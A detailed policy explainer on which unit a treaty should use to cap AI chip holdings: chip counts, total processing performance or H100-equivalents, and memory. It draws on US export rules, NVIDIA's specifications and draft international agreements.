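# Metrics for capping AI chip holdings: chip counts, aggregate performance and memory

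## What a ceiling on AI chip holdings limits, and what chip specifications measure

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built mainly for training or running AI models. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Training a leading AI model takes thousands of these chips working together, which makes them a natural target for regulation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reasons for regulating them: large data centres are easy to detect, a few firms dominate key steps of chip production, and only one user can hold a given chip at a time, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy.

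A ceiling on AI chip holdings would limit how much a state or company may have at any one time. No known treaty sets one. Its drafters would have to choose what to count. The simplest option is the number of chips. Another is computing performance, measured either in H100-equivalents (multiples of the H100, a chip that the American company NVIDIA released in 2022) or in total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export controls, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A ceiling could also count memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips read and write their memory. The choice matters because a new chip can score four times as high as an old one on one of these measures and nine times as high on another.

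### What the chip does

An AI model is mostly a large set of numbers, called weights. To run the model, a chip fetches weights from memory, multiplies them by the numbers that represent the input, adds up the products and passes the results to the next step. Nearly all of the arithmetic consists of multiplying and adding grids of numbers in this way. NVIDIA's chips have dedicated circuits for it, called tensor cores, which process a small grid in a single instruction. The memory sits in stacks beside the processor, inside the same package, which is the finished part that a customer buys. A package may hold one or several dies, each a single piece of processed silicon.

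A chip's headline specification is its peak operations per second, which makers state in teraFLOP/s (trillions of calculations per second) or petaFLOP/s (thousands of trillions). This is the chip's speed with all its arithmetic circuits in use, and real workloads run well below it.

The peak depends on how many bits the number format uses for each number: 16 in FP16, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. Shorter numbers let the same silicon do more calculations per second but usually cause more errors, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP). On the H100, going from FP16 to FP8 doubles the peak. The H100 has no FP4 circuits, but NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, has them. The largest number on a data sheet may be a speed that few customers use. NVIDIA reports that its own 4-bit format often comes within about 1% of FP8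 accuracy, but industry experts told IFP in late 2025 that AI companies were not yet using Blackwell's extra FP4 speed to train models.

Makers also advertise speeds that assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the values. Speed without this shortcut is called dense performance. NVIDIA's H100 page lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s for FP16 and 3,958 for FP8, both with an asterisk for sparsity, so the dense figures are about 990 and 1,979. Halving the advertised figure does not always give the dense one. For a server with eight B300 chips, NVIDIA lists 144 petaFLOP/s of sparse FP4 and 108 of dense FP4, a ratio of four to three. The same page advertises ten times the throughput of an older server for a new one, but according to the small print, the new server's figure assumes sparse FP4 and the old one's assumes dense FP4.

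The other two specifications concern memory. Capacity, in gigabytes, determines how large a model fits on the chip and how many users' requests it can process together. Bandwidth, in terabytes per second, determines how quickly the model's weights reach the arithmetic circuits. Comparing NVIDIA's H200 with its H100 shows the combined effect of both, because the chips have the same peak performance but the H200 has more and faster memory. In a preliminary NVIDIA benchmark, the H200 ran Meta's language model Llama 2 70B 1.9 times as fast as the H100, partly because it handled 32 requests at a time instead of 8.

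Training processes large batches of data at once, so the chip uses each weight many times after fetching it from memory, and calculation speed tends to limit how fast training runs. Text generation produces a word or part of a word at a time and rereads the weights each time, so the arithmetic circuits are often idle while data arrives from memory.

Data sheets also list power draw and the speed of the links between chips. Link speed matters a good deal when thousands of chips work on one model, but none of the four candidate units includes it.

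### Reference chips

The table gives dense performance in teraFLOP/s. "Est." marks a figure calculated from a ratio or a related figure, "none" marks a format the chip does not support, and a dash means the sources named below the table list no figure.

| Chip | Release | Dies per package | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 (80 GB) | 2020 | 1 | 312 | none | none | 80 | 2.04 |
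| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 1 | 990 | 1,979 | none | 80 | 3.35 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 2024 | 1 | 990 | 1,979 | none | 141 | 4.8 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 2024 | 1 | 148 (est.) | 296 | none | – | – |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2025 | 2 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 192 | 8 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2025 | 2 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 288 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | by 2025 | – | – | 1,500 (est., 8-bit) | none | – | 3.2 (est.) |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 2 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 22 |

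The A100, H100 and H200 rows follow NVIDIA's product pages for the SXM versions, the modules used in large servers. The H20 is a chip from the H100's generation, Hopper, that NVIDIA cut down to satisfy US export rules. Its FP8 figure comes from IFP, and the FP16 estimate is half that, the usual ratio for Hopper chips. The Ascend 910C estimates are calculated from IFP's comparison with the H200, which put the H200 about 32% ahead in processing power and 50% ahead in bandwidth. Rubin's specifications are preliminary, according to NVIDIA, and its count of two dies comes from the hardware news site Wccftech. IFP noted in 2025 that Google's TPUs, the main alternative to GPUs at some American AI companies, do not support 4-bit training, so they would have no figure in an FP4 comparison.

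The performance figures in the B200 and B300 rows are one-eighth of what NVIDIA lists for an eight-chip server. NVIDIA's technical article on the same chips gives peaks 11% higher, at 5,000 teraFLOP/s in FP8 for both chips and 15,000 in FP4 for the B300. The memory columns show the maximum from the technical article, and the server page's figures work out somewhat lower per chip.

### Three kinds of limit

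US export controls have mostly relied on a performance threshold for individual chips. A chip above the threshold needs a licence for certain destinations, and the H100 and H200 exceeded the TPP threshold almost tenfold as of December 2025, by IFP's count. Such a threshold limits the performance of each chip but not the number of chips. NVIDIA designed the H20, for example, to stay under the threshold, though the US government later required a licence for it as well. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's FP8 performance, but IFP estimated that operators worldwide would have installed about 1.46 million of them by the end of 2025, which together have the FP8 performance of roughly 218,000 H100s.

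A limit on shipments restricts how much may cross a border, or leave a factory, in a given period. It does not account for chips that the buyer already has, makes at home or smuggles in, and it lets the total keep growing. A country that may import 100,000 chips a year and retires none can add 400,000 in four years. Rules do not always distinguish shipments from holdings. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, counted exports from the start of that year against country allocations of TPP, but its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) calls them "installed base" allocations.

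A ceiling on holdings covers all the chips a holder has, whatever their origin, so a holder at the ceiling can add new chips only by giving up old ones. This makes it stricter than a limit on shipments but also harder to administer, because someone has to find out what the holder had when the ceiling took effect. The rule must also define holding, since one company may own the chips in a data centre while another owns the building and a third rents the computing time. BIS made the owner of the chips the applicant for its data-centre authorisations. A ceiling that likewise counted chips against their owner would not stop a company from renting capacity beyond its own allowance. Renting is common; according to IFP, for example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek owned Hopper chips and used the newer Blackwells through the cloud.

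*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that comes close to a ceiling of this kind. It would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, together outside monitored facilities. Larger concentrations would remain legal under monitoring, so the draft does not cap a country's total. It would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. These thresholds refer to the total calculations in a run (FLOP), whereas chip specifications give calculations per second (FLOP/s), and the similar abbreviations are easy to confuse.

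The total number of calculations a set of chips can do depends on its speed and how long it runs. Sixteen H100s running at half of their FP8 peak do about 1.6 × 10^16 calculations per second, so they would reach a total of 10^22 in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Limiting a developer to a small holding therefore delays a large training run without making it impossible, and the length of the delay depends on how well the cap's unit measures the chips' speed.

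### Five tests for a unit

1. The unit should track what the parties want to limit. If they worry about large training runs, operations per second is the natural candidate. If they worry about how many copies of an AI system a holder can run at once, memory has a stronger claim. A ceiling meant to cover both needs either two numbers or a compromise.

2. The unit should add up across a mixed stock, that is, chips of different makers, designs and generations. Counting packages always yields a total, but the total treats an A100 and a Rubin as the same thing. Performance units weigh the chips, and then the weights depend on the specification: one Rubin is worth 4 H100s in FP16, 8.8 in FP8, 6.6 in bandwidth and 3.6 in memory capacity.

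3. Inspectors should be able to check it. Sastry and colleagues hold that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. That is fair for a count of known models, less so for performance, because an inspector who looks at a package cannot see its speed and has to multiply the count by somebody's data sheet. The two official ratings of the B300 show that the parties would have to agree on which data sheet. Model names do not settle the matter either. NVIDIA sold the A100 with 40 or 80 GB of memory at the same peak performance, so an inspector who recorded only "A100" could total the operations but not the memory.

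4. Makers should find it hard to design around. Any unit that leaves out a useful property invites chips that are strong in exactly that property. The H20 is the clearest case so far: IFP describes its processing performance as significantly degraded and still rates it highly competitive for some inference work (running a trained model), measured by performance per dollar. The threshold in that case applied to single chips, but a ceiling on total operations would offer a similar reward for leaving operations out and putting memory in.

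5. The unit should keep its meaning as hardware changes. Between the B200 and the B300, FP8 performance did not move and FP4 performance rose by half. From the B200 to Rubin, FP16 performance grows 1.8 times and FP8 performance 3.9 times, so two ceilings that looked interchangeable in 2025 would be a factor of two apart a year later. Counting chips drifts further. If the draft treaty's limit were 16 chips of any kind instead of 16 H100-equivalents, a holder with 16 Rubins at half of their FP8 peak would reach 10^24 FLOP in 83 days.

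## The case for counting chips

The number of chips is the only one of the four units that an inspector can establish by looking. Chips are discrete objects with serial numbers, and in a large data centre they sit in near-identical racks. NVIDIA's NVL72 rack holds 72 chips, so a site with 200,000 would fill about 2,800 racks. Whatever the chips' speed, an inspector can count the racks, open some at random to confirm what they hold, and compare the serial numbers with the maker's sales records. The inspector can also use serial numbers to catch a holder who presents the same chips at two sites.

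A limit set in performance units depends on which official rating it uses, and the B300 is not the only chip with two. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), NVIDIA rates Rubin's 4-bit performance at 50 petaFLOP/s for inference and 35 for training. A cap on total 4-bit performance would therefore allow 43% more Rubins if it used the training rating instead of the inference rating, while a cap on the number of chips would be unaffected.

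A chip count is also easier for non-specialists to understand. Legislators can compare a limit of 200,000 chips with real projects. The British company NScale, for example, planned to supply Microsoft with roughly that many across four sites, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026). If the chips were H100s, the same limit in TPP would be about 3.2 billion, which few people could relate to a real project.

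### Counts in announcements, TPP in the rules

American officials use counts in public even when the legal unit is different. BIS wrote its country allocations of January 2025 in TPP, but the White House announced them as the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs per country. A government that signed an agreement with Washington could double its allocation. Companies that met security requirements could buy the equivalent of 320,000 GPUs over two years, and orders up to roughly 1,700 GPUs needed no licence. The announcement described the doubled allocation as 100,000 of "today's advanced GPUs", which ties the number to the chips of early 2025, but it did not name a chip model. BIS never enforced these rules. It said in May 2025 that it would not, and it formally rescinded most of them in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*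 (2026).

Also in May 2025, Reuters reported a draft deal under which the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips a year, probably through 2027 and possibly until 2030. According to TrendForce's summary of the report, *U.S. Reportedly to Greenlight Millions of NVIDIA's Most Cutting-Edge AI Chips* (2025), a fifth of the chips would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. The chips that counted as "most advanced" would have changed over time, from Blackwells at first to possibly Rubins later. Reuters described G42's share in terms of computing power instead, as up to four times what the Biden rules had allowed. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips going to the Emirates unless only certain preapproved entities take part, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

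In March 2026, Alper and Nellis of Reuters described a draft US rule on worldwide chip exports that also used chip counts. Installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could qualify for an exemption if the exporter monitored them and the buyer ran software that kept them from joining a larger cluster. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government, and installations of up to 200,000 could require visits from US export control officials. For exports of 200,000 or more, the US was considering requiring investment in American data centres or security guarantees. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* that the department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason. An official told Bloomberg Government that the discussions had been preliminary.

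This draft may not have used a plain count. Reuters wrote of "chips", but Bloomberg gave the levels of 1,000 and 200,000 in GB300 GPUs, the version of the B300 that NVIDIA pairs with its own central processor. By FP8 performance, 200,000 of those equal about 455,000 H100s. The drafters may have wanted to count GB300s, or somebody may have converted a performance figure into GB300s for readers.

Such conversions are routine. The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP. TechCrunch put that at about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same threshold equals about 333 B200s. Both of the rules that BIS published use TPP, while the counts come from announcements,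 a draft deal and a draft that the department withdrew. That record is good evidence that people find counts easier to talk about, but weaker evidence that a count works as a legal unit.

### What one chip is

A treaty that limits the number of chips has to define a chip, and NVIDIA has changed its own definition of a GPU twice since the start of 2025. The company names its large systems after the number of GPUs that NVLink connects. Its Blackwell rack was called the NVL72 because it had 72 packages, each with two dies. In March 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that this way of counting "was wrong" and that each die would now count as a GPU, according to Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. The coming Rubin rack therefore became the NVL144, although the research firm SemiAnalysis pointed out that it still had 72 packages. Its planned successor, Rubin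 Ultra, has four dies per package, so NVIDIA called a rack of 144 packages the NVL576, as heise's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains.

In January 2026 NVIDIA went back to counting packages and renamed the Rubin rack NVL72. Dion Harris, a senior director at the company, told journalists that it wanted to be consistent with Blackwell, CRN Asia reported. By March NVIDIA had redefined NVL144 as a rack of 144 Rubin Ultra packages and NVL576 as a group of eight racks with 72 packages each, according to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*. The die totals below use the figure of four dies per Rubin Ultra package that The Decoder reported in March.

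| Date of label | System | Label | Packages | Compute dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2025 | Blackwell rack | NVL72 | 72 | 144 |
| March 2025 | Rubin rack | NVL144 | 72 | 144 |
| March 2025 | Rubin Ultra rack | NVL576 | 144 | 576 |
| January 2026 | Rubin rack | NVL72 | 72 | 144 |
| March 2026 | Rubin Ultra rack | NVL144 | 144 | 576 |
| March 2026 | Eight Rubin Ultra racks | NVL576 | 576 | 2,304 |

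An inspector who relied on the label "NVL144" could thus be looking at 144 dies or 576. The choice of unit also changes how fast a stock appears to grow. Huang said in the same keynote that the four largest American cloud providers had bought 1.3 million Hopper GPUs in 2024 and already 1.8 million Blackwell packages in 2025. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) equates those packages to 3.6 million dies. Purchases therefore rose by 38% if counted in packages, or 177% if counted in dies.

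The parties can solve the naming problem by writing a definition into the treaty and ignoring NVIDIA's labels. Packages are more practical to count than dies, because the maker ships packages and an inspector can see them. The number of dies tracks performance more closely, at least between neighbouring generations. A B200 package has 2.3 times the FP8 performance of an H100, but each of its two dies has only 1.1 times as much. However, the dies sit under cooling equipment, so an inspector would have to take the number per package from the maker's documents. A treaty that counted dies would also have to specify compute dies, since the memory stacks in the package contain silicon dies too.

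Even under a clear definition, very different objects would each count as one chip. The American company Cerebras makes a single processor from almost a whole wafer, the disc of silicon that other makers cut into dozens of dies. This processor would use up one unit of the allowance whether the treaty counted dies or packages.

The same rule would penalize NVIDIA's LP30, a chip Groq designed for fast text generation. It is a single die with 1.2 petaFLOP/s of FP8 performance and 500 megabytes of memory, and Patel and colleagues describe a rack with 256 of them. That rack has about a quarter of the FP8 performance of a 72-package Rubin rack, and its on-chip memory totals less than half of what one Rubin package holds. Yet it would count 3.5 times as much as the Rubin rack toward a cap on packages. A holder near the cap would have good reason to avoid small chips, even for work that suits them.

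Counting boards, the trays that a technician slides out of a rack, would be even quicker but would make the differences worse. One LP30 tray carries 16 packages of one die each, while one tray in the newer Rubin Ultra rack carries four packages of four dies each. The two trays count equally by boards and by dies, but the LP30 tray counts four times as much by packages, even though a single Rubin Ultra package has far more computing performance than all 16 LP30s together.

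### Three to one in chips

National totals raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas's paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. Harithas wrote that the gap in computing power was even larger because the American chips are better. His figures are projections from SemiAnalysis data and exclude smuggled chips. One heading in the paper gives 4.8 million for China, but the parts add up to about 4.6 million.

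Those parts make it possible to check the remark for the Chinese side. They are 790,000 A800s and H800s, which NVIDIA made for China before the US extended its ban to them in 2023; 1.9 million H20s and B20s; and 1.9 million of Huawei's Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs. If every A800 and H800 matched an H100, every B20 performed like an H20, and every Ascend were a 910C, the 4.6 million chips would have the 8-bit performance of about 2.5 million H100s. The real figure is probably lower, since the A800 is a version of the much slower A100 and the 910B is weaker than the 910C. The same calculation isn't possible for the American total, because it mixes NVIDIA's chips with those of Google, AMD, Intel and Amazon, and the paper does not break it down.

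If a treaty had frozen both countries at these numbers, the ratio in chips would have been about three to one, but the ratio in computing power was probably larger. China could also have replaced its 1.9 million H20s one for one with better chips and stayed within its ceiling. If the new chips matched the H100, that exchange alone would have added the FP8 performance of 1.6 million H100s.

Harithas's own calculation shows that comparing aggregate performance is not necessarily more accurate than counting chips. He multiplied 2.21 million H100s, the projected holdings of the main American AI developers at the end of 2024, by 4 petaFLOP/s each. The result was about 30 times the 300,000 petaFLOP/s that China aimed to have in its national computing network by 2025. But 4 petaFLOP/s is the H100's FP8 speed with sparsity, and using the dense speed would halve the ratio. The paper does not give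 the number format behind the Chinese target, which also covers one network rather than the national stock. The three-to-one ratio from counting chips is crude, but it does not depend on any of these choices.

Harithas also doubts that national totals of any kind are decisive. He thinks the important question is whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one of its developers to match the American ones. He thought it could already build clusters of about 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American training runs at the time. A chip count measures this concentration fairly well if the treaty applies it to single sites or companies, where the chips are often of one model.

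### Listed classes and limits per chip

One way to make a chip count workable is to apply it only within a listed class of chips. Some list is necessary, or the ceiling would cover the processors in phones and game consoles. US rules already use lists; the 12 million TPP figure in the November 2026 rule, for example, covers only chips and systems in certain export control categories. If a class contains a single model, all its chips have the same specifications, so a count measures the stock as well as any performance unit would, and an inspector needs only the model name and the number of chips.

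The parties would still need technical specifications to define each class of chip. For example, one US tariff, as the law firm Pillsbury describes it, covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls within both ranges, but the H100, which has the same TPP, has too little bandwidth. Drafters would have to negotiate such boundaries for every class, but only once per model, and inspectors would not have to repeat the work at each site.

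A larger drawback appears when a holder has several classes of chip. Separate caps of 100,000 H200s and 100,000 B300s let a holder have 200,000 chips in total, but don't let it trade unused room under one cap for more of the other chip. The treaty could allow such trades only by setting an exchange rate between classes, which means weighting chips by performance after all. New models are also a problem, because a chip is either forbidden or unlimited until the parties list it, and whoever benefits from that default has a reason to delay the listing.

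The other fix is to combine the count with a performance limit for each chip. A rule might allow a holder 100,000 chips of at most 16,000 TPP each, just above the H100's rating of about 15,800. The holder's total could then not exceed 1.6 billion TPP, even if chipmakers later released faster chips. Inspectors would count the chips and check that each model was permitted, but they would not need to add up the chips' performance.

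This closes the main gap in a plain count, but it bars the holder from every chip above the limit, including ones that would do the same work with less electricity. The permitted chips may also become hard to buy. By March 2025 Huang was telling customers that there were "not many" circumstances in which Hopper was still fine, and makers have little reason to keep producing a chip that only treaty parties want.

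The definition of a chip also becomes more important. A B200 package has a TPP of 36,000 and contains two dies of 18,000 each, so a limit of 20,000 TPP would ban it if applied per package but allow it if applied per die. The combined rule sets only a maximum for each holder's total performance. A holder with 100,000 H20s would have used up its whole allowance with less than a sixth of the performance of another holder's 100,000 H100s, so a country that depends on weaker chips would have grounds to object that the same chip limit allows it less performance.

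## The case for adding up computing performance

A limit on total performance avoids most of the trouble over what counts as one chip. A Blackwell rack has a total TPP of about 2.6 million whether an inspector counts 72 packages at 36,000 each or 144 dies at 18,000 each. Small chips also no longer use up too much of the allowance, since the rack of 256 LP30s has only about a quarter of a Rubin rack's TPP. A country could not raise its computing power by swapping H20s for H100s one for one, because each H100 would use as much of the allowance as almost seven H20s.

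Adding up computing performance depends on giving each chip the right weight. The most detailed official method for weighting chips comes from US export controls.

### The TPP formula

The first US controls on AI chips, issued in October 2022, multiplied a chip's bit length by its trillions of operations per second (TOPS). Commenters told the government that there were several ways to calculate this. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced it with TPP, a more precise version of the same idea:

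TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Makers count this as two operations on their data sheets, so BIS put a 2 in the formula to match. A published teraFLOP/s figure already includes that 2, so anyone starting from a data sheet only needs to multiply that figure by the bit length.

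NVIDIA's dense FP16 figure for the H100 is 989 teraFLOP/s (rounded down from 989.5), or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. The TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 989 × 16, which is 15,824. A drafter who doubled the 989 again would get 31,648 and count each H100 as two.

Multiplying by the bit length cancels out the speed that most chips gain from using shorter numbers. BIS gives the example of a chip exactly at its threshold of 4,800, which could do either 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. The H100's FP8 speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s times 8 is 15,832, which differs from its 16-bit result of 15,824 only because of rounding.

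BIS also decided several questions that a ceiling would raise. If the two inputs to a multiplication have different lengths, the longer one counts. Sparse speeds do not count. The speed must be the highest that the maker claims in its manual or brochure, so the higher of NVIDIA's two ratings of the B300 would count. If a chip has different TPPs in different number formats, the highest counts.

The exporter of a chip with several processing units adds up their TPPs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the sum covers everything on a circuit board, so a maker cannot get under the threshold by splitting a powerful processor into several small ones. CSET also notes that a die can have a higher TPP when it leaves the factory than in the finished chip, because makers often reduce its performance during testing and packaging. A ceiling on holdings should therefore apply to finished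 parts, or the total would depend on when the chips were measured.

### H100-equivalents

H100-equivalents can express TPP on a more readable scale. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, one H100-equivalent is 989 teraFLOP/s in FP16, or a TPP of 15,824. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities is thus a TPP of 253,184. The draft also uses 15,824 for the combined FP16 speed of 16 H100s in teraFLOP/s. Both figures are 989 multiplied by 16, where 16 is the number of bits in the first case and the number of chips in the second. A reader who ignores the units could easily mistake the TPP of one chip for the 16-chip limit.

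A related draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rounds the H100's performance to 990 teraFLOP/s. That gives a TPP of 15,840 per chip and 253,440 for 16 chips. The difference is only 0.1%, but "16 H100-equivalents" isn't a complete definition until the parties agree on the H100's rating.

Scher and colleagues chose operations per second because they consider it the most relevant measure for comparing chip designs. They think other properties, such as high-bandwidth memory, also matter for training, but less overall. They give no measurements to support this ranking in their commentary on the definition. The ranking suits a draft that limits training runs by their total operations better than it would suit a treaty on running models. The draft also has a separate memory limit, so it does not rely on operations alone.

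A performance unit also makes it less important to decide which processors are AI chips. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, and would count the capacity of any chips that could be configured to train or run AI models. Their examples of clusters above the limit include an NVIDIA rack, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and a group of 32 Google TPUs, and the same limit applies to all of them. Under a chip count, the parties would first have to agree that these chips belong in the same class.

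### The US country allocations

The closest precedent for a ceiling in TPP is the AI diffusion rule that BIS issued in January 2025. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the rule's central change as requiring a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. BIS would normally approve licences for 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and refuse them for China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

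The rule allocated every other country 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). BIS would presume approval for applications up to that amount and refuse those beyond it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) gave small buyers a separate allowance. A company could receive 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence, unless it was in an embargoed country or had its headquarters in one. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company and to purchases from all suppliers combined, so a buyer couldn't multiply the allowance by using subsidiaries or placing many small orders. The buyer had to certify that it had not yet reached the limit, and email BIS when it did.

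The table converts these limits, and two reporting thresholds from the same rule, into numbers of chips. It uses a TPP of 15,824 for the H100 and 60,000 for the B300. The B300 figure is NVIDIA's higher FP4 rating, 15,000 teraFLOP/s, multiplied by 4.

| Provision | TPP | H100s | B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,924 | 13,167 |
| Reporting threshold for buyers in partner countries | 253,000,000 | 15,988 | 4,217 |
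| Small buyer's limit per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 448 |
| Single shipment to a small buyer that the exporter must report in advance | 3,200,000 | 202 | 53 |

All four figures are close to round numbers of H100s (50,000, 16,000, 1,700 and 200). BIS probably started with a number of H100s and converted it into TPP. If so, the drafters could discuss the limits in chips and still have a rule that covered chips of any design.

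The allocations counted only chips that BIS had licensed since the start of 2025, so a country with 40,000 H100s from 2024 could have acquired another 49,924 under the standard allocation. The provision also made no deduction for chips that wore out or left service, so the total could only rise. Scher and colleagues instead count a broken chip as a working one only until inspectors have certified its destruction.

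The 790 million limit also excluded some chips in the country. Companies with BIS approval for their data centres had their own allocations, some of which rose over time, and BIS stated that chips exported to them would not count against the host country's allocation. Purchases under the small-buyer exception needed no licence, so they would not have counted either. A company that bought the maximum in each of the three years would have received about 5,100 H100s under the exception.

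According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS abandoned the rule, whose main requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, and planned to replace it. BIS's public dashboard, which was meant to show how much of each allocation was left, is dated 15 January 2025, the day the rule was officially published.

The text stayed in the regulations long after the policy ended. As of 8 June 2026, eCFR's *Regional stability* still contained the worldwide licence requirement. A copy that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026 still had instructions for exporters to calculate the total TPP of each item and to file separate applications for countries with a TPP allocation.

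The rule is therefore good evidence that a government can draft a limit in TPP and fit it into an existing licensing process. Exporters already had to know each chip's TPP to tell whether they needed a licence, so they would only have had to multiply it by the number of chips. But the rule isn't evidence that such a limit would hold, because no country ever reached an enforced allocation.

### Chips below the threshold

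The allocations counted only the most powerful class of chips, those with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies made with modern transistor designs. CSET describes it as a rough measure of how advanced a chip is. Using this measure let BIS lower the TPP threshold to 1,600 without also catching many older data-centre chips and gaming cards.

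Some such floor is sensible for a rule on individual exports, but it creates a large gap in a ceiling, because many weak chips can add up to more computing performance than a few strong ones. NVIDIA's H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 and falls outside the class. IFP's estimate of 1.46 million H20s in operation by the end of 2025 comes to 3.5 billion TPP, more than four times a country allocation. A country with an allocation could have imported all of them without using any of its 790 million TPP.

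Some chips with a TPP above 4,800 would also have been left out of the count. CSET lists NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card, among the chips that never need a regular licence, because NVIDIA does not design or market it for data centres, and the diffusion rule kept an exception for such products. But a TPP of 4,800 is close to the A100's 4,992, and two chips with the same TPP should count equally if the purpose is to measure computing power.

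A treaty could close the gap by counting every chip above a much lower floor, or by counting all chips at a site once their total passes a certain level. Scher and colleagues take the second approach, with a limit of 16 H100-equivalents on the combined performance of a group of chips, however weak each one is. They set the limit high enough that individuals would rarely reach it by accident. Inspectors would have more work, because they would have to add up gaming cards as well as data-centre chips.

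### Number formats

The most serious problem with TPP is that BIS takes the highest value across all number formats. This made no difference for the A100, H100 or B200, because their speed doubles each time the bit length halves, but it does affect the B300 and Rubin. The next table multiplies NVIDIA's dense speeds by the bit length and compares the results with the H100. The B300 has two rows because it has two official ratings.

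| Chip | TPP in FP16 | TPP in FP8 | TPP in FP4 | H100-equivalents by FP16 | H100-equivalents by highest TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | none | none | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| H20 (FP16 est.) | 2,368 | 2,368 | none | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | none | 1 | 1 |
| B200, server page | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| B300, server page | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
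| B300, technical article | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Rubin, preliminary | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 4.0 | 8.8 |

A B300 counts as 3.8 H100s under BIS's method, although it has only about 2.5 times the H100's speed in FP16 or FP8. NVIDIA gave it extra FP4 circuits, which raise its TPP by half. That extra speed counts toward a holder's cap even if the holder has no use for FP4.

The effect on a country allocation would be considerable. Suppose a country put its whole 790 million TPP into a single cluster and trained a model with 10^26 operations, the level above which the same rule controlled exports of unpublished models. At half of peak speed, the run would take the following number of days:

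| Chips bought with 790 million TPP | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,924 H100s | 47 | 23 | – |
| 13,167 B300s | 70 | 35 | 12 |

A country that trained in FP8 would need 35 days with B300s but 23 with H100s, so buying the newer chips would cut its training speed by a third. But if it could train entirely in FP4, the B300s would finish in half the time the H100s need. The same total TPP therefore allows very different amounts of training, depending on the chip and the format.

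TPP rates the B300 at 3.8 times the H100. That ratio is too high for developers who train in 8 or 16 bits, as most apparently still did in late 2025, according to the experts IFP consulted. But it is too low for work that tolerates 4-bit numbers, because the B300 does 15,000 teraFLOP/s in FP4, 7.6 times the H100's best speed of 1,979 in FP8.

The cause is that the formula weights each operation by its bit length. A 4-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 16-bit one, even though a developer whose model works equally well in both formats gets the same result from either. This already affected comparisons between the A100 and the H100. An H100 has 3.2 times the TPP of an A100, but a developer who moved from FP16 on the A100 to FP8 on the H100 got 6.3 times the peak speed.

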